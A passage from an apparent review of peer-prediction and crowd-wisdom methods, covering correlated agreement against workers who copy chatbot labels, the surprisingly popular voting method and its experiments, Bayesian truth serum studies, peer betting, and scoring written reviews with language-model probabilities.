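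The method sorts the questions by the model's answer and applies correlated agreement within each group. In the restaurant example, if the guide looks only at restaurants with blue signs, visitors who follow the signs say "high" about all of them. They agree as often about different restaurants as about the same one, so they earn nothing. Honest visitors still earn 0.08 because their meals vary within the group. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' impossibility result, because the guide now knows which low-effort signal to look for.

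Copied answers don't cancel completely, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3,459 social-media comments that workers had labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and on 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Sorting by the model's answer reduced the correlation between copied labels but didn't remove it. Human labels still had more in common with one another than with copied ones if the requester and the cheats used the same model. When they used different models, much more of the correlation between copied labels often remained.

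They then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. On the chatbot comparisons, a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of the trials, these figures were 77% or less and 43% or less, so the ordinary method sometimes ranked cheats above workers. On the three tasks with social-media comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. In most cases, the requester could ask the model about half of the questions and still do better than the ordinary method.

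These cheats were easy to catch, since they copied answers unchanged from GPT-4 and older or smaller models. A worker can still gain under this method by forming her own opinion and then answering "toxic" whenever either her opinion or the model's answer is "toxic". Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching every such mixture may require checking a substantial number of answers against ground truth. Workers can also choose from many models now, and the requester has to guess which one they used.

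### Training a classifier on noisy labels

*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2020) also subtracts chance agreement, but the respondent is a classifier in training and its peer is a set of unreliable labels. The training penalty is the classifier's usual error on an example, minus its error when its prediction for one random example is compared with the label of another. Suppose 30% of images are violent, and labellers wrongly mark 60% of those as harmless but make no other mistakes. A perfect classifier disagrees with 18% of the labels, and one that calls everything harmless disagrees with only 12%, so ordinary training favours the useless one. When scored on agreement beyond chance, the useless classifier gets 0 and the perfect one gets 0.82 − 0.652 = 0.168. If the error rates depend only on the true class and add up to less than 1, label noise shrinks all such scores by the same factor,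 here to 40% of what correct labels would give. The ranking of classifiers therefore stays the same, and nobody has to know the error rates. But when one class is much rarer than the other, the classifier with the highest score may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

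## Choosing an answer when the majority may be wrong

At best, a payment rule gives an organizer honest reports. If honest respondents disagree about a question with one right answer, the organizer still has to choose, and the most popular answer may be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed the surprisingly popular (SP) method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each respondent votes for an answer and estimates what percentage of people will vote for each answer. The organizer averages the estimates and picks the answer whose share of the vote exceeds its predicted share.

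The SP method uses the same vote and prediction as BTS, but to choose an answer rather than to reward honesty. It assumes that respondents are honest and does not pay them.

### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

Many people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to expect that most others don't.

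Some made-up numbers show how the method uses that expectation. Suppose 90% of people would vote "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% vote "yes" if it isn't. Respondents know both figures and start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. By Bayes' rule, someone who leans towards "yes" then gives it a probability of 0.6, and someone who leans towards "no" gives "yes" a probability of 0.2. Each predicts the share of "yes" votes by averaging over the two possibilities:

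"yes" voter: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

"no" voter: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 60% vote "yes", and the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%. "No" gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 26.8%, so the method picks it. If Philadelphia were the capital, "yes" would get 90% against a predicted 76.8%, so it would win. A majority vote gives "yes" in both cases.

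Prelec and colleagues put the question to 33 people at MIT. According to Prelec, 67% said yes and on average they predicted that 77% would, so the method correctly chose "no". The same people also considered whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. This time 64% said yes, but the average prediction was only 59%, so the method chose "yes". The two majorities were almost the same size, so the method needed the predictions to distinguish the two cases.

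Weighting the votes by confidence would still have left "yes" ahead on the Philadelphia question, because both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if every respondent reasons perfectly. They construct two imaginary questions that such a method can't distinguish.

| | Question like Philadelphia | Question like Columbia |
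|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Prior probability of "yes" | 58% | 33% |
| "Yes" votes if "yes" is right | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if "no" is right | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |

### Why the right answer beats its prediction

Call the right answer a and the wrong one b. Let x(a | A) be the share of people who vote for a when a is right, and x(a | B) the share who would vote for a if b were right. The proof first shows that x(a | A) is larger. By Bayes' rule,

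x(a | A) / x(a | B) = (odds that a is right, given a vote for a) / (prior odds that a is right).

People vote for *a* when their evidence makes it likely enough, so a vote for *a* raises the odds that *a* is right. The ratio is therefore greater than 1.

Now take a respondent who thinks a is right with probability q. She predicts that a will receive

q · x(a | A) + (1 − q) · x(a | B).

This is an average of the actual share and a smaller one, so it falls below the actual share unless she is certain that a is right. If any respondents are uncertain, the average prediction for a is too low. With only two answers, the average prediction for b must then be too high.

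As under BTS, only the respondents need to know the prior and the two shares, and the proof assumes a very large group whose signals are independent given the right answer. Prelec and colleagues show that cruder predictions can also work. If each respondent in the Philadelphia example considers only the possibility she finds more likely, "yes" voters predict 90% and "no" voters 60%, for an average of 78%, and "no" still wins. Respondents who find the task too hard may predict an even split, which makes the method more likely to choose the majority's answer. If more than 57% of people on each side did that here, the method would wrongly choose "yes".

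The restaurant guide can use the same procedure to judge quality. At a bad restaurant, 30% of visitors say "high", while the average prediction is 0.3 × 0.757 + 0.7 × 0.567 = 0.62. "Low" is surprisingly popular, so the guide concludes that the restaurant is bad. At a good restaurant, 80% say "high" and the average prediction is 72%, so the guide concludes that it is good. A majority vote would give the same answers here, but it would misjudge bad restaurants if 60% of their visitors said "high". Visitors to those restaurants would predict 75% on average, so "low" would still be surprisingly popular and the SP method would still identify the restaurants as bad.

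However, the guide has to ask about the meal. Even a disappointed visitor believes there is a 0.533 probability that the restaurant is good. If the guide asked whether it was good, all the visitors would say yes and expect everyone else to agree, so no answer would be surprisingly popular. The proof allows for this by letting people use a cut-off other than 50%. If visitors vote "good" only when they are at least 80% sure, the vote splits as their experiences do.

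### The 2017 experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they knew.

| Questions | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 statements that a state's largest city is its capital | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people from MIT, surveyed separately | 48% fewer errors than majority voting |
| 80 true-or-false general-knowledge statements | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 14% fewer errors than majority voting |
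| 80 images of skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists, in two groups | Better agreement with the biopsies than majority voting |
| 90 twentieth-century artworks, worth more or less than $30,000 | 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, surveyed separately | Much less bias towards low prices |

Over all 490 decisions, the SP method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 decisions for which the paper compares methods that use confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than a rule that picks the answer whose supporters are most confident, but that difference could be due to chance.

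The art study shows how a majority can do worse than its members. Someone who doesn't recognise a painting may reasonably guess that it is cheap, because most paintings are. When many people vote, this same knowledge is counted once for each of them. The average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging a $100,000 work to be expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Because respondents predicted few votes for "expensive", that answer needed only about 25% of the votes to be surprisingly popular.

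The size of the gains depends on the choice of questions. The state-capital questions named each state's largest city, which invites the mistake people make about Philadelphia. For the general-knowledge quiz, the researchers used pilot surveys to select statements so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. On a more ordinary set of questions, the majority would make fewer errors for the method to correct. Even with statements selected this way, the gain on the quiz was small, perhaps because people often predicted a roughly even split, in which case the surprisingly popular answer is nearly always the majority's. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the quiz's statements, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies.

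Prelec and colleagues also simulated ideal respondents answering randomly generated questions. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86% of the time, while the SP method was almost never wrong in large groups. In simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents, however, its advantage was statistically significant only about 40% of the time, so a small study that finds no gain is weak evidence against the method.

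### Forecasts of games and elections

Later tests used questions about future events. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, collected forecasts of all 256 regular-season NFL games. They surveyed 100 Mechanical Turk workers a week and analysed the answers of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, about 18 a week on average. They first reported that the SP method predicted 174 games correctly, compared with 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people, counting a tie as half. In a *Corrigendum*, they corrected a coding error, which lowered the SP method's total to 170, slightly below the majority's.

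*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three more tests, all preregistered. The table shows the number of correct predictions.

| Events | Respondents | Majority | Confidence-weighted | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All the students | 116.5 | 120 | 111 |
| 216 football games | Top fifth in a football quiz | 127.5 | 129 | 130 |
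| 110 US election races in 2018 | All the respondents | 87 | 87.5 | 88 |
| 110 US election races in 2018 | Self-described experts | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| 110 US election races in 2018 | Perfect scorers in a politics quiz | 87.5 | 88 | 91 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly members of online basketball and betting forums | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 |

The SP method beat the other votes whenever the respondents had shown they knew the subject, but its lead over the next-best vote was one football game, three election races and 6.5 basketball games. Among self-described experts on politics, it came last. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, which used statistical models, beat every vote in the table, with 134, 95 and 317 correct predictions. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and these margins are too small to show that the SP method forecasts better than a majority.

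The difference from the state capitals isn't surprising. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes crowds in which some evidence is widely known and other evidence belongs to small groups. A respondent who remembers that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania has evidence that few others have, and it settles the question. Football fans mostly follow the same news, which can't tell them for certain who will win. Even in theory, the method only finds the answer that best fits the group's evidence, and that answer can be wrong because the weaker team sometimes wins. Prelec and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether an event is more likely than not "given current evidence".

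### Giving more weight to people who know more

The SP method counts every vote equally, although some respondents know far more than others. Goel, Reeves and Pennock had already proposed a way to measure how much each person knows in *Collective Revelation* (2009). Each person gives an estimate, then revises it in light of imaginary new evidence. Suppose two people both think that half of a restaurant's visitors enjoy their meals, and then imagine ten more visitors who all did. The first person's estimate should rise to 92% if it carries as much weight as two observations, while the second's should rise to only 67% if it carries as much weight as twenty. The mechanism gives the second person more influence, and pays both according to how well their answers predict other people's evidence. It requires the organizer to know the common prior.

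Predictions about other people can also reveal who is well informed. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) describes a method that weights each respondent by the gap between the probability she gives a statement and the average probability she expects others to give. The reasoning is that a respondent with no private evidence has no reason to differ from what she expects of others. If Ann says 90% and expects an average of 60%, her weight is 30. If Bob says 65% and also expects 60%, his is 5. Their combined forecast is 86%, instead of the simple average of 77.5%.

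In their test, 459 people each judged 100 of 500 school-level science statements. The researchers pushed the combined forecasts towards 0 or 100%, a standard correction for excessive caution. With this correction applied to both, the weighted forecasts scored 6.2 points higher than simple averages on a scale from 0 to 100. The improvement came from the harder statements, on which expertise was probably less evenly spread. A respondent who is confidently wrong and knows that few people share her view can also produce a large gap, so the weights help only if such people are rarer than real experts.

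Wilkening, Martinie and Howe later built confidence into the SP method itself in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022). They show that, in theory, their version always gives more weight to people with more informative signals, while the original doesn't always do this. Their version also outperformed the original on a set of 500 problems.

An organizer may want a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, Peker (2022) asks people for their own probability and their prediction of the group's average. He then compares the share of probabilities above the actual average with the share of predictions above it. If the average is accurate and the group is large, the two shares should match. Suppose the average is 60%, half the people give a probability above 60%, and 70% predict an average above 60%. The mismatch suggests that the average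 is too high, so the method replaces it with the 30th percentile of people's own probabilities. Peker finds that this works best in moderate to large groups whose members disagree strongly.

### Questions with many possible answers

With three or more answers, several can beat their predictions at once. For this case, Prelec and colleagues choose the answer with the highest value of

V(k) = x(k) · Σ g(i | k) / g(k | i),

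where x(k) is the share of votes for answer k and g(i | k) is the average share that people who voted for k predict for answer i. The sum runs over all the answers, including k. In the illustrative Philadelphia example, "yes" scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.22 / 0.66) = 0.8, and "no" scores 0.4 × (1 + 0.66 / 0.22) = 1.6. The sum works out to 1 divided by the answer's prior share, which was 75% for "yes" and 25% for "no". The formula therefore picks the answer with the highest ratio of actual votes to the votes people would have expected before they had any private evidence.

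This works if an answer's supporters always give it a higher probability than anyone else does. Suppose the first of three answers is right, but its supporters give it a probability of only 40%. People who vote for the second answer give that answer 55% and the first one 45%. The formula then wrongly picks the second answer, because that answer's supporters gave the first answer a higher probability than any other group did.

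Rankings are harder still, since four items have 24 possible orders and five have 120, too many for people to sensibly predict a percentage for each. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) ask respondents only which item or order they think will be most common, and then apply the method separately to each pair of items. They tested it on 720 people who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Combining votes with predictions improved the results even when each on its own was no better than guessing. If an organizer has to choose, a more detailed prediction may be more useful than a more detailed vote.

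For long lists, *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) asks each person about only a few items and combines the responses into a full ranking. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, tested this approach on data from 1,152 people. They measured agreement with the true order on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. When people ranked four items and predicted the most common order, the SP method raised agreement from 0.13 to 0.54 under a rule that counts each item's head-to-head wins, and from 0.40 to 0.62 under a rule that judges each item by its worst head-to-head result. Part of the larger gain probably came from the first rule's trouble with sparse data rather than from mistaken majorities, because the two rules started so far apart on the same votes.

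### When a correct majority loses

Suppose 70% of respondents vote for the right answer, but on average they predict that 75% will. The wrong answer then has 30% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the SP method picks it even though the majority was right.

The proof rules this out for a large group of ideal respondents, but real respondents can easily produce these numbers. People who know the answer may think it more obvious than it is. If they predict that 90% will vote for it, and those who are wrong predict 40%, the average prediction is 75%. The organizer could notice the problem, because in the model every prediction lies between the actual share and the share in the other possible state. Both sides' predictions should therefore be on the same side of the actual 70%, but 90% is above it and 40% is below. This check also gives false alarms, however. On the Columbia question, people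 on both sides tended to expect others to agree with them, and the method still got the answer right. The check would also miss the error if both sides predicted 75%, because the responses would look just like those to a question such as Philadelphia, where the minority is right.

Chance can produce the same failure. With 30 respondents, a 70% share has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a 5-point gap between the actual and predicted shares means little. Such a gap would reach two standard errors with about 340 respondents. Lee and colleagues describe a Cleveland Browns game against the Pittsburgh Steelers in which 22% of participants picked the Browns and the average prediction was 20%. The method chose the Browns, and the Steelers won. At most 33 of these participants took part in any week, so one fewer vote for the Browns would have changed the choice. Even the ten-point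 gap on the Philadelphia question, with 33 respondents, is little more than one standard error.

An organizer should therefore use the method when there is a tempting wrong answer and people who know better also know that others will choose it. A majority vote is safer if the informed respondents are probably already a majority and may assume that everyone knows what they know, or if the gap between votes and predictions is small for the size of the group. The organizer has more reason to look at the predictions when the majority is narrow. In the simulations by Prelec and colleagues, majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, while majorities of 55% were hardly better than chance.

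The group's combined evidence must also be enough to determine the answer. In an example by Goel and colleagues, Alice and Bob each see two of three tossed coins. If both honestly report one head and one tail, nobody can tell whether the three coins show two heads or two tails. When the evidence is sufficient, the method can handle questions that a prediction market can't, such as what would have happened under a different policy, because it doesn't need an outcome to settle bets.

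Respondents who care which answer wins can manipulate the method by predicting few votes for their favourite. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" would win if about 17% of the respondents voted for it and predicted that nobody would. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with BTS payments, which would have to be worth more to respondents than getting the answer they want. Schoenebeck and Tao, in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021), instead build a voting rule for people with such preferences. Their rule aims to select whichever of two alternatives most voters prefer, in an equilibrium where no group of voters could gain by changing their strategies together.

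## Whether the scores make people more honest

In theory, respondents expect to earn the most by answering honestly. But real respondents can rarely work out the score, and they may not believe a promise to reward honesty. To find out whether the payments change their answers, researchers need questions on which they can detect lying.

### Questions on which lying leaves a trace

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, answering carelessly or making an honest mistake.

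In their first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items in university laboratories. One group read that BTS scoring rewards honesty, and the top-scoring third of that group won $25 each. The researchers asked the control group to be honest and gave each member a one-in-three chance of winning the same $25. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The second experiment, with 117 students online, raised this reward to 25 cents and, after each answer, showed BTS respondents what they had earned. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

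| Experiment | Control | Control, paid per claim | BTS | BTS, paid per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

BTS almost cancelled the effect of paying people to exaggerate. It also worked better than a signed oath in a later experiment with 70 people, all paid 15 cents per claim. Those who had sworn to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those under BTS.

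Recognition of real items also fell slightly, from 58% to 54% in the second experiment when nobody was paid per claim. Perhaps the control group had exaggerated, or perhaps BTS made people reluctant to claim knowledge they had. Some false claims persisted whatever the incentive, probably because they were honest mistakes. In the same experiment, 54% of BTS respondents "recognised" the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably mistaking it for "interjection".

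The scores from the first experiment also show how much BTS depends on the honesty of the group. Among BTS respondents who weren't paid per claim, claiming an invented item scored −0.99 on average and denying it scored 0.34. In the control group paid to exaggerate, a claim would have scored 0.23 and a denial 0.08, because people in that group lied more than they expected others to, which made the lies surprisingly common.

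In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues used much larger groups on Mechanical Turk. They asked 3,854 people to toss a coin five times in private and paid them one cent for every head they reported. About half the tosses should have been tails, but the control group reported 43%. The other group read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the top third would win 50 cents. This group reported 47% tails, which eliminated a little over half of the excess heads. A similar experiment with dice and 3,007 people also brought reports closer to what honest reporting would give, though some people in every group still claimed five sixes.

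### Questions people may prefer not to answer honestly

Without such a check, researchers usually look at whether answers shift in the direction they expect honesty to move them. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously. According to Lehmann, one randomly chosen group read that BTS rewards truthful answers and got a link to Prelec's paper. To keep respondents anonymous, the researchers paid charities on their behalf. The incentives raised admissions of questionable practices, especially those that respondents thought harder to defend. This is consistent with the incentives overcoming embarrassment, but nobody could compare the admissions with what the psychologists had done.

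Weaver and Prelec had a better benchmark for one kind of exaggeration. They asked 114 people, in four groups, to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. When the hypothetical vote used BTS, 47% were in favour, or 50% among people who had first practised on recognition questions. But in a similar test by Barrage and Lee, which Lehmann describes, BTS removed only part of the exaggeration. Support was 40% when donations were real, 81% when they were hypothetical and 66% under BTS. Warning people about the tendency to exaggerate worked as well.

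Two tests on attitude questions were registered reports, in which reviewers approve the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers collect data. Neither found the effect it tested for.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), repeated an earlier study by Schoenegger in which BTS had changed the answers to four out of seven philosophical questions. In the repeat, which had 706 participants in the UK, none of the seven differences between BTS and the control group was significant, though one missed the threshold by only a few millionths. The average difference was no larger than chance would produce. But people have little reason to lie about philosophical questions such as determinism. If the control group was already answering honestly, BTS would not have changed the answers even if it worked perfectly.

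Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, used more uncomfortable statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". They expected BTS to make people admit to more agreement, but in a sample of 877 people it lowered reported agreement. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25.0 in the control group and about 23 in the two BTS groups, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Paying some bonuses halfway through, to show that the researchers kept their promises, made no difference.

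Neville and Williams suggest that people may have tried harder to please researchers who were scoring them. They also concede that some statements may not have been embarrassing. A young, educated person might agree without much thought that younger people are more productive at work, but disagree after thinking about it. Carelessness could explain part of the result, because random answers average 30 and more careful ones would lower the total. But to explain the whole difference, BTS would have had to get roughly a quarter of respondents to answer carefully instead of randomly. Only one of the BTS groups took longer than the control group, and only in the first half of the survey. The result is evidence against the assumption that BTS increases admissions, but it doesn't settle whether people lied more or less.

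### The instruction or the payment

In nearly all these studies, researchers told respondents that honesty would be rewarded but didn't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and compares it to an old technique in which psychologists pretend to connect people to a lie detector. If respondents believe the claim, it doesn't matter whether there is a formula behind it. Lehmann concludes that there is very little evidence about BTS itself, but that the claim makes reports slightly but robustly more accurate. "Robustly" is hard to defend after the two registered reports.

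Telling people that the Bayesian truth serum rewards honesty can strongly affect their answers. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 ways of motivating people to rate online content. According to Lehmann, the raters who read this claim were more accurate than those whose pay depended directly on accuracy.

The BTS formula can't explain the improvement in the coin experiment. The result of a fair toss carries no information about other people's tosses, so someone who tosses tails should expect the same share of heads as someone who tosses heads. Stochastic relevance therefore fails, and BTS gives neither of them a reason to be honest. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads. They take this as support for the assumption behind BTS, but honest reports of fair tosses can't produce that pattern.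 It more likely appears because people who lie expect others to lie.

The payments can't explain the donation vote either. In the BTS group without practice, people moved away from voting in favour, even though a vote in favour scored 0.35 and a vote against scored −0.10. Nobody saw those scores before voting. The change must have come from the instruction or from the prediction question, which only the BTS groups answered.

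Some experiments separate these influences. Schoenegger and Verheyen offered one group a chance at an equal bonus for "quality", without mentioning truth, and gave another group the prediction questions without a bonus. Extra money alone made no significant difference. Predicting other people's answers changed the responses to one of the seven questions, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and another test found no differences between any of the groups. Frank and colleagues likewise found that raising the control group's pay to match that of the BTS groups didn't make its answers more honest.

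Frank and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the claim from that of the scores by showing some people the current score beside each possible answer. With dice, this didn't significantly improve on the claim alone. Showing the scores had more effect when 1,904 people chose their own pay, from $0.10 to $1, for a quiz about state capitals. More of those who saw the scores chose $0.80. Frank and colleagues interpret this as better information, but somebody who sees a score beside every answer can pick the answer with the highest score.

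Weaver and Prelec removed the claim altogether. They asked 27 people which items they recognised and showed them what each answer paid, without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. Overall, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for the earlier control group and 13% for the earlier BTS group. They made fewer false claims as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they made significantly fewer than the control group.

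This is the best evidence that BTS payments can change behaviour without the claim, but it is weak. The sample was tiny, and the comparison groups came from another experiment. The payments were also fixed in advance from earlier scores, so nobody's pay depended on what others in the group did. Participants could learn that claiming to know an unfamiliar name loses money. That is easier than learning to be honest in a group whose members determine one another's scores. Players in the Halloween experiment who faced that task mostly learned to coordinate instead.

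### Payments that respondents can understand

A researcher can avoid the problem by using a payment simple enough to explain. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) turns each answer into a bet on how many people will say yes.

In the restaurant example, the guide announces that it expects 70% of visitors to say "high". With $10 at stake, a visitor who says "high" earns 10 cents for every percentage point the actual share is above 70% and loses 10 cents for every point below. A visitor who says "low" makes the opposite bet. After a bad meal, a visitor expects 56.7% to say "high", so she expects to gain $1.33 by saying "low" and lose $1.33 by saying "high". After a good meal, she expects 75.7% to say "high", so she expects to gain $0.57 by saying "high" herself. If everyone gives the same answer, the guide cancels all the bets. Visitors must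 accept the guide's 70% figure but don't have to make predictions of their own.

In the first experiment, participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the real one. They could draw a marble from the real box before guessing, but only if they did a tedious task first. Lehmann points out that the instructions explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was best, so the experiment tested the payments themselves. Paying for correct guesses raised the share of participants who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting achieved nearly two thirds of that increase without using the right answer.

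The second experiment was a health survey during the pandemic, with questions such as whether people had stood less than six feet from someone in a queue the day before. Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, an earlier account of the work, describes such behaviour as stigmatised and easy to deny. Respondents bet on whether more people would admit to it than in the previous week. They admitted to more of it than people who received a flat fee, and Baillon and colleagues rule out that mentioning the previous week's figure was enough to change the answers. But the method assumes that people accept that figure as their starting point. Anyone who thought compliance was slipping could expect to profit by answering yes, whatever they had done themselves.

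Peer comparison can also make people work harder on forecasts. Lehmann describes a study by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people answered ten forecasting questions. One group earned more for coming close to the predictions of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. That group was about as accurate as a group scored on the real outcomes, and both were more accurate than people whose pay didn't depend on their answers. However, the superforecasters' own pay depended on the real outcomes, so participants had a good reason to treat those predictions as a stand-in for the truth. People might not work as hard if they were compared with ordinary peers.

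Explaining a payment can also backfire. In *Belief Elicitation* (2020), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a scoring rule that sets the chance of winning a prize. Participants had to report a probability that the researchers had given them, so they had nothing to work out or hide. Yet when they received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. They seem to have misunderstood what the payments rewarded.

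In a 2021 review of ways to elicit beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha found that complex incentive schemes do not systematically work better than simply asking people. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, quotes their description of most such schemes as "extraordinarily difficult to fathom" and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Leaving them out seems right as a default for surveys. They are most worth testing on questions that take effort to answer and questions where respondents gain by exaggerating, since the clearest effects so far come from those two cases.

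### What to pilot and measure

A pilot should include some questions whose answers the designer can check, either against records or because the items asked about are invented. The designer should count denials of true things as well as false claims, because a method that makes people answer "no" more often will reduce false claims even if it doesn't make them more honest. The designer should also check that the invented items aren't real, since Weaver and Prelec counted "capacitance" as invented, although it is a real electrical quantity. If none of the answers can be checked, the designer should ask a separate group which answers they would find embarrassing before treating more admissions as a sign of honesty.

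Designers can also use the pilot data to check whether honesty pays, as respondents are promised. People who give an answer should predict a higher share for it than other people do, and true answers to the checkable questions should earn more than false ones. Lehmann mentions a study by Zhou and colleagues in which honest respondents didn't earn the most. A designer who gets the same result should not tell respondents that honesty maximises their pay.

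To learn why answers change, the designer needs more than one control group.

| Groups to compare | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Flat fee, with and without prediction questions | The effect of thinking about other people's answers |
| Flat fee, and a random bonus with the same average value | The effect of extra money |
| BTS bonus with the claim that honesty pays, and the random bonus | The combined effect of the claim and the payment |
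| BTS payments and random payments, both shown after each answer without the claim | The effect of the payment alone |

Apart from the first comparison, every group should answer the same prediction questions at the same point in the survey.

These comparisons need large samples. If 10% of people admit to something under a flat fee, a designer needs nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. The designer should also record how long people take, how many drop out and whether they believe the claim. Predictions are a large part of the extra work, and Weaver and Prelec suggest collecting them from only a small random sample and using them to score everyone else. If the same people will answer repeatedly, the pilot should run for several rounds, because they may need time to learn which answers earn more.

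## Scoring language models by how well their answers predict each other

Most of the scores described so far need a short list of possible answers. The restaurant guide can count how often visitors say "high", or ask them to predict that frequency, but it can't count matches between written reviews, because two reviews are almost never identical. Using a language model can get around this problem, because the model assigns a probability to any text. The same approach can score answers written by language models, including answers that nobody available can check.

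### Turning a review into a forecast

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole review. The guide can do this twice for Bob's review, once with Ann's review in the prompt and once without it. Ann's score is the difference

log P(Bob's review | Ann's review) − log P(Bob's review).

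Suppose Bob complains that his soup was cold. When the model reaches the word "cold", it might assign a probability of 0.02 without Ann's review and 0.20 after reading her complaint about lukewarm food. That word adds log(0.20 / 0.02), or 2.30, to Ann's score. If her review had praised the piping hot food and reduced the probability to 0.01, the word would have lowered her score by 0.69.

If the only possible reviews are "high" and "low" and the probabilities are correct, a visitor who had a low experience expects a score of 0.04 for saying "low" and −0.05 for saying "high". When everyone is honest, the average score is the mutual information between two visitors' reports, about 0.018.

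*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use a language model in this way. Its basic score is only the first of the two terms. This is the 2005 method with the logarithmic rule, except that the model replaces the guide's prior. One version also estimates the difference between the two terms. Ann can't affect the second term, so subtracting it doesn't change her incentives, but it stops her score from falling just because Bob wrote a long review.

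The guarantee depends on how good the model's forecasts are. Lu and colleagues assume that using these forecasts instead of the correct probabilities would lower the average log score by at most ε. Under this assumption, a reviewer whose peer is honest can gain at most ε by lying. Lu and colleagues call the assumption strong, and nobody can check it directly because the correct probabilities are unknown.

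A shared writing style can also make one review predict another. To reduce this effect, Lu and colleagues first had a model rewrite the reviews in a standard format. For reviews of scientific papers, a second version of the method also puts the paper's abstract in the prompt, so a reviewer gains little by repeating it. This removes a low-effort signal that the designer knows about, as the requester's own model does in the method for catching crowd workers who copy.

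They tried the method on reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020 and of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. Scores fell when they deleted every other sentence of a review or replaced it with a review of a different paper or restaurant. For the papers, human reviews scored higher than reviews by GPT-4, which scored higher than reviews by GPT-3.5, and adding the abstract widened the gap between human and model reviews. Both models are now out of date, so human reviews may no longer score higher than those by current models.

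### The better informed can predict the less informed

In slides for a 2026 conference, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea behind their version with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. Rolling along a straight line as long as the larger circle's circumference would take three turns, and bending that line into a circle adds another. The obvious but wrong answer is 3, the ratio of the two circumferences. The puzzle appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, and whoever set it got the answer wrong.

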